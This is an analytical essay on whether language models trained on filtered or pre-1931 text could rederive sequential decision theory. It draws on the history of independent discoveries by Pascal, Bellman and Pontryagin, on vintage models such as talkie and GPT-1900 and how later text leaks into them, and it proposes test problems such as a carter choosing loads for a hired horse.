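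Mathlib, the library Zhang's project built on, resembles a filtered corpus in that it has very few results on differential equations and control theory. The standard proofs need differential equations, so Zhang used a theorem about random sequences that tend to fall. The rest of the foundation was general probability. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and, with help from language models, finished in three months of part-time work. One seemingly obvious statement about an average took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Mathlib was enough to support the result, but Zhang already knew the algorithms and had a written proof to follow.

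Some methods adjust the policy directly and use no value function. The *policy gradient* measures how the average return changes with some adjustable number θ in a policy that chooses actions at random. Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p,

d/dθ of the average return = average of ( return × d/dθ log p )

where p is the probability of everything that happened. Its logarithm is a sum of terms, some for the policy's choices and others for the world's responses. The world's terms don't depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero and the owner can estimate the gradient without knowing the odds.

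Suppose the owner of a broken machine repairs it this year with probability θ = 0.5 and acts optimally afterwards. Repairing returns 43.1, which gives a gradient estimate of 43.1 / 0.5 = 86.2. Idling returns 38.8, which gives −38.8 / 0.5 = −77.6. The average of the two estimates is 4.3, exactly the advantage of repair, but they vary so much that the owner would need many samples to measure it. Subtracting 41 from both returns leaves the average unchanged and reduces the estimates to about 4.2 and 4.4. But Recht warns that subtracting a million from every reward can make the method a million times slower.

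### Which steps are hard

| Result | Retained mathematics | The new idea | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman equation with a last step | averaging in stages | replace the tail of a plan | low |
| Endless discounted problems | contraction theorem | repeat the equation on guesses | low |
| Adjoint equation | Lagrange multipliers | treat motion as a constraint | low |
| Linear program | duality | count discounted visits | moderate |
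| Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation | Taylor expansion | cost as a function of the start | moderate, but high at kinks |
| Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning | stochastic approximation | sample the Bellman equation | moderate, but high for the proofs |
| Policy gradient | derivative of a logarithm | choose actions at random | moderate |
| State and belief | conditional probability, Bayes' rule | decide what to keep track of | high |
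| Large-scale reinforcement learning | not enough by itself | run experiments | no derivation available |

These grades are for a reader who knows the retained mathematics well but has no one to suggest the next step. Nearly every row would be easier with a written derivation to follow. In November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could often prove a statement someone had already put into Lean, but could not reliably translate statements into Lean or design the framework. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models could take a research paper and translate its definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean, so part of Zhang's judgment is out of date. This is strong evidence that current models can follow a derivation as short as that of the Bellman equation, but weaker evidence that they would think of one, because the paper being translated supplies the question and most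 of the answer.

Posing the problem means deciding what counts as the state. Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, argues that almost everyone misunderstands this notion, though it looks trivial in the factory, where the machine is either working or broken. He points out that Bellman and a standard later textbook both used the word "state" to explain the term when introducing it. He defines the state as the information from the past that is necessary and sufficient to calculate the rewards, the permitted actions and what happens next.

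That definition takes work to apply. In Powell's example, a company buys and sells electricity using a large battery. If tomorrow's price depends on the last three prices, the state must include all three, along with the charge in the battery. If the company also uses a forecast of tomorrow's wind, it has to model how that forecast will change, which brings in the forecast for the day after, and so on up to the planning horizon. The modeller has to work out the state and the laws of motion together, because each depends on the other.

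The problem is hardest when something important is unknown. Suppose the factory's machine breaks with probability 0.2 or 0.8 each year, and the owner initially considers the two equally likely. If the machine survives a year, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the reliable kind from 50% to 80%. At a repair price of 20, only the reliable kind would be worth repairing, so two machines that look identical may need different treatment. The solution is to include the 80% in the state. "Broken, 80% likely to be reliable" is then an ordinary state, and the Bellman equation applies as before.

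That solution uses only elementary probability, yet specialists still disagree about it. *Bandit problems* are the simplest case of learning by trial: someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Powell cites a tutorial on reinforcement learning that says bandit problems have no state, although another research tradition had long solved them by treating the belief about the payoffs as the state. A model could learn every fact in the table and still not work out that the equation should include its own uncertainty.

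The last row of the table is different because the missing knowledge is empirical. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning for language models as "more art than science". Its experiments used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes, and some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

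One of their largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic. Training used two programs, one to generate answers and the other to update the model, and rounding differences made them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The update divides one of these probabilities by the other, so it is sensitive to such errors. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling on its success rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The size of this effect can't be predicted from the policy gradient formula. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 61,000 processor-hours to study similar questions about training models that act over many steps.

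Removing papers like these might therefore delay someone who wanted to train a powerful agent for as long as it took to repeat the experiments. It would do less to stop a model from planning, because a planner who knows the odds, like the factory owner, needs only two equations and no training run.

### What removing the ingredients would cost

A developer worried about rederivation might try to remove the theory's ingredients as well. The developer would have to start with averaging in stages, but statisticians use it whenever they combine results from different groups, and geneticists use it to predict the offspring of mixed populations.

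Removing the calculus of variations would damage physics most. *Optimal control and numerical software* (2014) says that the most fruitful applications of the calculus of variations have been in theoretical physics, especially the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the laws of motion. *Control and optimisation of irreversible processes in non-equilibrium systems* (2025) gives the example of light taking the quickest path through a material, from which the laws of reflection and refraction follow. It also matches Bellman's method with the Hamilton–Jacobi form of mechanics and Pontryagin's with the Hamiltonian form. Removing both forms would deprive physicists of two of the main ways of describing motion.

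The connection appears in places that a filter's designers would have no reason to check. *Local-realistic Bohmian trajectories* (2022) is about the interpretation of quantum mechanics and has nothing to do with decisions. It uses a method of the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory that starts with one auxiliary function and leads directly to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *Structure-Preserving Optimal Control of Open Quantum Systems via a Discrete Contact PMP* (2025) is about control, but much of its argument is ordinary constrained optimization. Once time is divided into steps, the standard multiplier theorem gives the adjoint equation.

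Lagrange multipliers are just as widespread. Scientists use the adjoint equation to infer hidden causes from measurements, such as the structure of rock from the way seismic waves pass through it. *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) calls the derivation with multipliers standard for time-dependent problems of this kind. *Imbedding Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the adjoint method as a direct generalization of backpropagation, the calculation developers use to find how each weight in a neural network affects its errors. A corpus that explained how to train an image classifier would therefore contain a special case of the adjoint method.

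Removing just one ingredient would achieve little, because several overlapping routes lead to the theory. Without the calculus of variations, a reader could divide time into small steps. Without the contraction theorem, the reader could solve the factory problem for the next hundred years and ignore the later years, which together are worth less than 0.01. Without the Bellman equation, linear programming still gives the right policy and the value function.

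The developer could instead keep the mathematics and remove texts that pose decision problems, since posing the problem is one of the harder steps. That would remove ecology texts on foraging birds and medical texts on treatment rules, along with control textbooks. It would also help only until a user posed a decision problem to the model. A user who asks whether to repair a machine, and gives the earnings, the repair price and the chance of a breakdown, has supplied the states, actions and rewards.

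## How people discovered the theory more than once

Several people worked out parts of sequential decision theory before the subject had a name, while studying gambling, geometry, reservoirs, arms inspection and air combat. If they reached the same result independently, knowing only the ordinary mathematics of their day, the result is probably close to that mathematics, and a capable model with the same knowledge might reach it too. This argument depends heavily on their having worked independently, so it matters who had read or talked to whom.

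### Dice, curves and reservoirs

In 1654 the French mathematicians Fermat and Pascal worked out how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop playing before their game is over. One of the mathematicians did it by reasoning backwards. In their letters, translated in *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, each gambler has staked 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the first to win three fair rounds takes all 64.

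Pascal began near the end of the game. A player who leads 2–1 will either win the next round and take 64, or lose it and be level, in which case each player's share is 32. The leader should therefore get the average, 48. A player who leads 2–0 will either win 64 or move to a 2–1 lead worth 48, so that position is worth 56. A 1–0 lead will become either a 2–0 lead worth 56 or a tie worth 32, so it is worth 44.

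Fermat instead counted all the ways the remaining rounds could go. From 1–0 the game needs at most four more rounds, which can go 16 ways, and the leader wins in 11 of them. His share of the 64 is therefore also 44. Pascal wrote that counting had been his first thought too, but it was so laborious that he looked for a shorter method. He was pleased that "the truth is the same at Toulouse and at Paris."

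Pascal and Fermat were, however, both answering a question from the same gambler, the Chevalier de Méré. Pascal's players also have no decisions to make during the game, so his calculation includes the expected value of the next state but no maximum over actions.

The argument for replacing part of a plan with a better one is almost as old. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the curve down which an object slides from one point to another in the shortest time. His brother Jakob argued in 1697 that every piece of the fastest curve must be the fastest way to cover that stretch, since otherwise swapping in a quicker piece would make the whole trip faster. Pesch (2012), in *Carathéodory on the Road to the Maximum Principle*, traces Bellman's principle of optimality to this argument.

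Constantin Carathéodory came much closer to the modern theory. Pesch finds the equation later called Bellman's in Carathéodory's 1935 book, and closely related equations in a 1926 paper, almost 30 years before Bellman's version. Carathéodory was looking for a more direct approach to the calculus of variations, not a way to steer a machine, and his equation doesn't cover chance or limits on the controls.

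In the 1940s, the French engineer Pierre Massé studied a problem that involved both choice and chance. The operator of a hydroelectric dam has to decide how much water to release now without knowing how much rain will come. Massé weighed the value of using water today against the expected value of keeping it, and published a book on the subject in 1946.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied a similar choice in munitions inspection. In his method, an inspector tests items one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. In 1949 Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick derived the best stopping rules by working backwards, comparing at each point the cost of deciding now with the expected cost of testing one more item and then continuing in the best way. Their work extended Wald's, so it was not a separate discovery.

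### RAND and Moscow

The other main discoveries came from two groups with military sponsors. One was at RAND, a research organization in California that the United States Army Air Force had set up after the war. Bellman went there as a consultant in the summer of 1949. According to his autobiography, excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he came to the subject by asking a colleague, Ed Paxson, what interested RAND. Paxson suggested decisions that take place in stages.

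Bellman soon noticed that one of his equations was easiest to solve by describing what to do rather than by finding the unknown function, which he had never seen before. He also kept using the same technique to derive new equations, and decided to call it the principle of optimality. A colleague objected that the principle wasn't rigorous, and Bellman agreed and added that it wasn't precise either.

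Rufus Isaacs, also at RAND, found a similar principle for games of pursuit in the early 1950s. He came to regard it as a truism and later regretted mentioning it only by title in his book. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games in which the players' moves change the situation they face next. With only one player, such a game is an ordinary sequential decision problem.

Magnus Hestenes, another RAND mathematician, studied how an aircraft can get from one position to another in the least time. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) reports that his 1950 memorandum separated the aircraft's state from the pilot's controls and contained an early form of the maximum principle. He didn't publish the results elsewhere for about 15 years.

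The second group was in Moscow. Lev Pontryagin, a leading topologist, turned to applied mathematics around 1952, partly under pressure from his institute and its Communist Party organization. He often invited engineers to speak at his seminar on applied problems, according to *Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control* (2003), a history by a member of the same institute. In 1955 his group met members of the Soviet air force and discussed the same kind of interception problem that Hestenes had studied. Pontryagin took the first important step "during three sleepless nights", and he published the maximum principle in 1956 with Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz Gamkrelidze.

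Their version allowed for limits on the controls, such as an engine's maximum thrust. But their first theorem was wrong in general. Pesch and Plail explain that its condition guaranteed the best path only in linear problems. Boltyanskii showed in 1958 that in other cases the condition was necessary but not sufficient.

| Work | Problem | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal, 1654 | dividing stakes | backward recursion with chance | choice |
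| Jakob Bernoulli, 1697 | fastest curve | the replacement argument | chance and a value function |
| Carathéodory, 1926–1935 | calculus of variations | Bellman's equation in continuous time | chance and limits on controls |
| Massé, 1946 | reservoirs | choice and chance over time | a general theory |
| Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949 | when to stop testing | backward recursion with choice and chance | decisions that change the system under study |
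| Hestenes, 1950 | fastest flight path | early maximum principle | limits on controls |
| Bellman, from 1949 | decisions in stages | general recursion and policies | at first, the link to control |
| Shapley, 1953 | games with changing states | recursion with an opponent | a separate treatment of one player |
| Pontryagin's group, 1956 | interception | maximum principle with limits on controls | chance, and at first a correct general theorem |

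### How many separate discoveries there were

The discoveries in the table were not all independent. Arrow, Blackwell, Girshick, Hestenes, Bellman, Isaacs and Shapley all worked for RAND at some point in the late 1940s or early 1950s. They could hear one another's talks and learn which problems RAND cared about. Their results count as more than one independent discovery but fewer than five in an estimate of how hard the theory is to find.

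Isaacs and Bellman both worked at RAND, but that doesn't prove that either copied the other. Wendell Fleming, who also worked there, guessed that they found their principles independently. He remembered a seminar at which Bellman solved some problems by dynamic programming and Isaacs remarked that his own methods would solve them too. Bellman disagreed, and the two repeated their positions several times. They evidently had different methods in mind, but they had come to similar problems through the same employer.

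The better evidence comes from people who were further apart. Massé published before Bellman took up the subject, and Carathéodory published earlier still. Fleming says Bellman overlooked Carathéodory's work. Hestenes and Pontryagin were on opposite sides of the Cold War, which slowed but did not stop the exchange of mathematical ideas. They came from different mathematical traditions, but both had military sponsors who wanted to intercept aircraft.

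Researchers in both the United States and the Soviet Union also solved a simpler problem. A car on a straight track, with limited power to accelerate and brake, must come to rest at a given point as soon as possible. The fastest way is to apply full power in one direction and then in the other. *session 9* (2013), a course blog post, credits Donald Bushaw with solving this in a 1952 Princeton thesis and says A. A. Feldbaum solved it in the Soviet Union at about the same time. Feldbaum later helped draw the Pontryagin group's attention to such problems, so the Moscow discovery also followed earlier Soviet work.

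Much of the evidence that the discoveries were independent is what the discoverers said afterwards. Boltyanskii and Gamkrelidze told Pesch and Plail that the group hadn't known the comparable conditions in the calculus of variations. That may be true, though a standard American book on the subject had been available in Russian since 1950. The two men also disagreed about how much credit Pontryagin deserved. Bellman's memory wasn't always reliable either. He said he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide his mathematics from Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, but Wilson didn't take office until 1953, and MacTutor's *Richard Ernest Bellman* dates Bellman's first publication on dynamic programming to 1952.

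A larger weakness is that histories record successes far more often than failures. Five discoveries would suggest an easy step if ten people had tried and a hard one if a thousand had, but nobody knows how many tried and failed. A few failures do appear. Italian writers had discussed the gamblers' problem since at least 1494, and Pascal wrote in 1654 that de Méré had never managed to solve it. Until Fermat's letter arrived, Pascal thought he was the only person who knew the correct division.

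Even a low success rate may be enough for a model to rederive the theory, because someone can run the model many times. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing the Bellman equation and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. The person running the model would still have to recognize the right answer, which is easier with a small problem, where they can check the solution by listing every plan.

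### Sequence comparison around 1970

The method for comparing sequences looks like an even better example of repeated discovery. Joseph Kruskal and David Sankoff, who edited a 1983 book on the subject, listed inventors in several fields. Taras Vintsyuk used the method for speech recognition in 1968, and Hiroaki Sakoe and Seibi Chiba developed a similar one in Japan a few years later. Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published their version for proteins in 1970. Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer published one for correcting strings of characters in 1974.

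These people worked in different countries and on different data, so many of them plausibly didn't know of the others. But Bellman's ideas had been in print for more than a decade. Vintsyuk's title mentions dynamic programming, as does one of Sakoe and Chiba's, so these researchers recognized that a known method fitted a new problem. Needleman and Wunsch's title doesn't mention it, so they may have learned the method elsewhere or worked it out themselves.

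The episode is therefore weak evidence that a model could rediscover dynamic programming from scratch. It is better evidence that someone who already knows the recursion will find new uses for it, and a model trained on biology texts would already know it.

The timing also suggests a common cause. By 1970, laboratories could record speech digitally, biologists had protein sequences to compare, and programmers had files to search. All three groups also had computers that could fill in the tables.

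### Why it took 250 years

If the theory is so close to ordinary mathematics, it is odd that nobody found the general version sooner. The calculus of variations dates from the Bernoullis' work in the 1690s, but Pontryagin's group did not publish the maximum principle until 1956.

The control theorists Sussmann and Willems argued in 1997 that mathematicians came very close to the theory in the nineteenth century. By William Rowan Hamilton's time, mathematicians had two tests for a best curve, one from Euler and Lagrange and one from Legendre. Hamilton restated the Euler–Lagrange test using a function that no longer contained velocity. If he had kept velocity as a separate variable, part of that test would have required the function's slope with respect to velocity to be zero, and Legendre's test would have required its second derivative with respect to velocity to be zero or negative. These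 are the usual signs of a maximum, so the natural guess would have been that the best velocity maximizes the function.

Karl Weierstrass later proved essentially that guess, but in a form that obscured its simplicity. When the condition is written as a maximum, it no longer needs a derivative with respect to velocity, so there is no obvious reason it should fail when the velocity has limits. The maximum principle is then easy to guess. On this account, the mathematics had been available for decades, but unhelpful notation had hidden the next step.

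The account benefits from hindsight, and its authors admit to a professional bias in favour of their subject. Their chain of guesses also ends in a statement that is false without an extra multiplier, although Oskar Bolza had noticed the need for one by 1913. Proving the corrected statement takes a long argument. Bellman was wary of this kind of reconstruction, writing that "scientific developments can always be made logical and rational with sufficient hindsight."

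Sussmann and Willems also describe a cool reception when the Soviet group presented the maximum principle at a congress in 1958. Some mathematicians considered it a minor addition to the calculus of variations, which would support the idea that it was a short step from existing theory. But a result can seem more obvious in hindsight, and the critics may have had other reasons to dismiss it. Pontryagin was notorious for his anti-Semitism, and many people thought the result was mainly for military use.

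### Demand and computers

Another explanation for the delay is that few people needed the theory. Pesch and Plail describe how faster aircraft made the old simplified equations inadequate and gave air forces a reason to ask for the quickest flight paths. Jurdjevic, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, likewise connects the new subject to practical problems of the mid-1950s in which the controls had limits. People first tried the calculus of variations, which had developed around smooth curves. Its users had seldom dealt with limits such as an engine already at full power.

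Computers mattered too. An engineer might describe an aircraft by its height and speed, with 100 possible values for each, and plan 100 steps ahead with 10 control settings. Working backwards takes 100 × 100 × 100 × 10, or 10 million, evaluations. A person doing one every ten seconds would need about 14 working years, while a machine doing a hundred a second would finish in 28 hours. Bellman said that inventing algorithms hadn't been very interesting before computers were freely available, and that their arrival was a large part of why he turned to numerical solutions.

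This explanation fits Pontryagin's group well, since they published about a year after meeting the air force. It also fits Massé and Wald, who each had a practical problem to solve, though neither needed an electronic computer. It fits sequence comparison best, because the demand and the machines arrived together. Carathéodory's case also supports it, because he had the equation without any practical demand for it, and for decades few people used it. In a 1936 lecture he said that ideas too far ahead of their time "may sleep for centuries on the shelves of our libraries."

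If only demand and computing power were missing, the long delay is weak evidence of how long a filtered model would take to rederive the theory. A user who asks for the quickest way to bring a drone home supplies the demand, and the model already runs on a computer far faster than any at RAND. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, because very few people spent those 250 years trying to control machines with limited power.

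The gamblers' problem fits less well. Gamblers had wanted an answer for at least 160 years before Pascal solved it, yet his solution needs only a few sums. They had lacked the idea that the fair value of an uncertain prospect is its average payoff. That favours the narrower claim that the recursion is easy to find for anyone who understands expected value, as a filtered model would.

Hestenes had a practical need for the theory and the mathematics to develop it, but he didn't reach the general result that the Moscow group later found. He was trained in Chicago's strong tradition in the calculus of variations, and he shared its assumption that the controls could always vary a little in any direction. Pesch and Plail suggest that the Moscow group did better because it knew less of the classical theory. A model trained on the classical textbooks might pick up the same assumption as Hestenes.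 But this compares only two groups, and they differed in other ways. Pontryagin had engineers in his seminar, while Hestenes blamed his delay in publishing on administrative work.

Bellman's own experience is the hardest to reconcile with the view that demand was enough for people to discover the theory. He developed dynamic programming for problems involving chance while also working on control problems with two talented colleagues. They used the calculus of variations on the control problems and filled hundreds of pages with calculations, but small changes to a problem altered the whole solution. He realized only later that an engineer wants a policy, and that dynamic programming would produce one. He wrote that he "should have seen the application of dynamic programming to control theory several years before."

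## Models trained on text older than the theory

People took so long to put sequential decision theory together that a cutoff date can filter it out. A *vintage language model* is trained only on text from before a chosen date. English books and journals from before 1931 cover probability and the calculus of variations, but Wald, Bellman and Pontryagin did their work on sequential decisions later. A model trained on the earlier texts would have the ingredients without the finished theory, and nobody would have to judge which articles are about planning.

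Asking a modern model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute for training one on older text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's aether theory did not. The model was right 87% of the time when it could recognize the episode, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised the names and symbols. The test used only five episodes, but the model seems to have been remembering the history rather than judging the theories.

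A date cutoff still leaves some of the theory in the text. Pascal's backward calculation dates from 1654. In 1875 Arthur Cayley set a lottery puzzle in the *Educational Times* in which a player draws a ticket and either keeps its value or draws again, up to a fixed number of times. The puzzle is almost the same as the dice game, and Cayley solved it by working backwards. Farming magazines of the 1920s may well contain advice like the pear grower's.

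### What talkie could do

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when they left out questions about things unknown in 1930. The two models were similar on basic language and number skills.

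The most relevant experiment so far is a programming test. The vintage models had never read about digital computers, so the researchers put several short Python functions in the prompt, then asked for a new one, allowing 100 tries per problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. For instance, when the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

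Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that kept making small edits could also find the right one within 100 tries. The prompt supplied most of the program. To rederive the Bellman equation, a model would have to find the method itself, with no similar example to edit.

The developers hoped to release a much stronger model, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, in summer 2026, but do not appear to have done so by early October. *Chronologic* (2026), a September benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes only the 13-billion-parameter talkie. On its knowledge questions, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

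### Rediscovering physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of discovery, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model could fail this test and still rederive planning theory, because general relativity required a new account of gravity and difficult geometry, while the Bellman equation for a problem with a last step follows from two facts about averages.

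Michael Hla (mhla) made a less ambitious attempt in early 2026 with GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens of text, nearly all from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he gave one version experimental results that the physics it had learned could not explain, and had it reason about why. The results concerned the glow of hot objects, the electrons that light knocks out of metal, and radioactive decay.

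Hla trained the model by reinforcement learning on physics problems of this kind before putting these questions to it. He reports a score of 0.58 on his own set of problems, but does not explain the scale or how he marked the answers. He also chose the version saved when the score was at its highest, so a fresh test would probably give a lower score. If the rewards favoured answers closer to modern physics, the training taught the model some modern physics.

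GPT-1900's training data may also have contained some of the answers. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 "includes some post-1900 data". According to mhla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the models trained on physics problems were also trained on physics texts from as late as 1904. Max Planck explained the glow of hot objects in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. Another of Hla's models was trained on text up to the same date and, according to mhla's *GPT-1905*, has knowledge of Planck's early work. GPT-1900 could therefore have given a correct answer about hot objects from memory. Hla has since made a separate series of models using only pre-1900 text, which is a better basis for any claim of rediscovery.

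### How later text gets past a date

Talkie can correctly name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with phrases too modern for their supposed date, but it missed some. Modern text can get into the data when a library catalogue gives the wrong year, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book.

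Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurements in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model with 7.2 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, then asked it and several other vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Each question described an event, and an answer counted if it added a specific, correct detail. Under a stricter rule, it also had to give the year.

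| Model | Text ends | Events before that date | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| 1913 model, best chat version | 1913 | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

*Share of events described correctly, under the more lenient rule.*

GPT-1900 appears to have the least leakage, but it also recalls the least. If each model recalls leaked events as easily as the events it was meant to read about, dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that about 1.7% of later events leaked into talkie's text and about 1.5% into GPT-1900's. These estimates are very rough, since GPT-1900's figure is based on two or three answers, any of which could have been a lucky guess. They are probably also too low, because a leaked event is likely to appear in fewer documents and so be harder to recall. A stronger model trained on the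 same text would recall more of the leaked events.

Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to misdated volumes. For journals and other series, a catalogue may give the year the series began instead of the year a volume was published. An early version of their model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included later volumes of the US House of Representatives' journal, a series that began in 1789.

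The same mistake could let in the founding papers of sequential decision theory. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper by Bellman on dynamic programming in 1952 and Shapley's paper on games in 1953. Because the journal began in 1915, a filter that dated each paper by the journal's first year would accept both for a model with a 1930 cutoff. Asking the model about presidents and wars would not reveal the leak.

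A better check would use the model's own predictions. Levine and colleagues measured how much probability talkie gave to the words in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events. It gave less probability to descriptions of events after 1930. Researchers could do the same with sentences from 1950s books on dynamic programming, and compare them with sentences on other mathematics from the same decade. If the model gave noticeably more probability to the sentences on dynamic programming, its training data probably included some writing on the subject.

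Teaching a vintage model to answer questions can also introduce modern ideas. During talkie's later training, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its answers, and the developers used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 as further examples. A smaller version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists after this training. The developers could use the original model, but it is much harder to question. Under the strict rule, the original recalled 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, while the chat version recalled 34.5%. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building every answer from a historical passage, using only the words in that passage and a short list of common ones like "the", but a modern model wrote some of the questions.

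### Why a failure would prove little

Vintage models are weak partly because their training text is full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. These figures are averages over many tests, and the loss is probably larger for mathematics, because a missing exponent or minus sign makes an equation false, whereas a reader can guess a misspelled word in a novel. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

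The models are also too weak for most scientific reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 35.6% on hard science questions for schoolchildren, most with four choices. Their own model scored 27.9% and GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, while guessing would give about 25%. If GPT-1900 can't answer questions meant for children, its failure to discover quantum theory would be almost no evidence about what a more capable model could discover.

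A success would be much stronger evidence than a failure. If a small model trained on poor text rederived the Bellman equation, and nobody could find a leak, a larger model trained on cleaner text would probably not need the theory in its training data either.

It is also unclear how much relevant mathematics talkie's training text contains. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, hoped that the developers would release the text. Outsiders could then check whether it includes the English textbooks on the calculus of variations and how badly scanning corrupted their contents.

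### A test with a carter and a horse

Nobody appears to have tested a vintage model on a sequential decision problem. A good test would avoid puzzles like Cayley's, where the only choice is when to stop, and use one where each choice changes what the person can do next. Here is an example in language that a reader in 1930 would have understood:

> A carter hires one horse for three weeks, and the horse is fresh. A heavy load earns him 14 shillings a week, and a light load 8. After a week of heavy loads the horse is as likely as not to be worn out, in which case it must rest the whole of the next week, and is then fresh again. Light loads do not tire it. Which load should he choose each week, to earn the most upon the average?

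In the last week the carter should choose the heavy load, because the horse's condition no longer matters to him. In the second week, a fresh horse earns an average of 14 + 7 = 21 shillings over the two remaining weeks with the heavy load and 8 + 14 = 22 with the light one, so he should choose the light load. In the first week, the heavy load is worth 14 + (22 + 14) / 2 = 32 and the light load 8 + 22 = 30, so he should choose the heavy load. He would not easily find this plan by common sense. Sparing the horse until the last week earns 30 shillings and working it hard throughout earns an average of 31.5, compared with 32 for this plan.

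A small change in the pay changes the plan:

| Pay for a heavy load | First week | Second week, if the horse is fresh | Third week | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 shillings | light | light | heavy | 27 |
| 14 shillings | heavy | light | heavy | 32 |
| 18 shillings | heavy | heavy | heavy | 40.5 |

With only eight possible plans, a model that guessed at random would almost certainly find the right one at least once in 100 tries. The researchers should instead count how often the model's first answer is right across many versions of the problem with different numbers, and require the model to give the average total as well as the plan.

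Evaluators should grade the numbers in a model's answers and ignore the style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese that explained Bitcoin in terms of ancient rituals involving jade. Its answer was completely wrong, though the grammar was perfect. A vintage model could write an equally convincing paragraph about managing horses prudently and still get the numbers wrong.

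If the model fails, the researchers can add help gradually. They could first advise it to consider the last week before the others, then tell it what a fresh horse and a tired horse are worth in that week, and finally show it a complete solution to a problem about another trade. How much help it needed would indicate which step it was missing. If it succeeds without help, they should ask for a rule that works for any number of weeks, because a model can solve the three-week problem by comparing all eight plans. They should then have it apply the rule to a ten-week hire and to a reservoir. A correct general rule that uses the horse's value the following week would be the Bellman equation in words.

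The modern twin should take the same test, along with simple questions about averages. If the twin can't solve the problem either, the test is too hard for models of that size and can't show the effect of the missing theory. Both models should see the problem in old and modern wording, because wording can affect the score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in older prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's score hardly changed.

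Even then, the twin differs from talkie in much more than its knowledge of planning, since it has read cleaner text and far more recent science. A better comparison would train two copies of talkie further, one on a few dynamic programming textbooks rewritten in 1920s prose with scanning errors added, and the other on the same amount of other mathematics. A vintage model with a later cutoff would not necessarily do as well. Hla trained one on newspapers up to 1964 but books only up to 1922, and in *GPT-1964* he calls it "mostly useless".

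The supply of old text limits how capable a model trained only on it can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Testing a model as capable as those of 2026 would probably require training on modern text, with the theory either filtered out beforehand or unlearned afterwards.

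## Language models asked to reinvent algorithms they had been made to forget

Making an existing model forget a result costs much less than training a new model without it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, August 2025) proposed using unlearning to test whether language models can produce knowledge or only repeat it. The experimenter would make a model forget a known theorem or algorithm, then ask the model to work it out again. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

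The model would have to forget the result's whole forget-closure, in which Yang includes even long chains of facts that lead to the result indirectly. The experimenter would then look for remaining knowledge by asking indirect questions, examining the model's internal activity, and checking whether a little retraining brings the result back. The model would receive a set of permitted axioms and tools only after these checks. The experimenter would test its answer with a proof checker or a hidden set of test cases.

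As with a filter, someone has to decide which parts of the closure to leave in place. In this test, that choice also determines how much the model has to work out.

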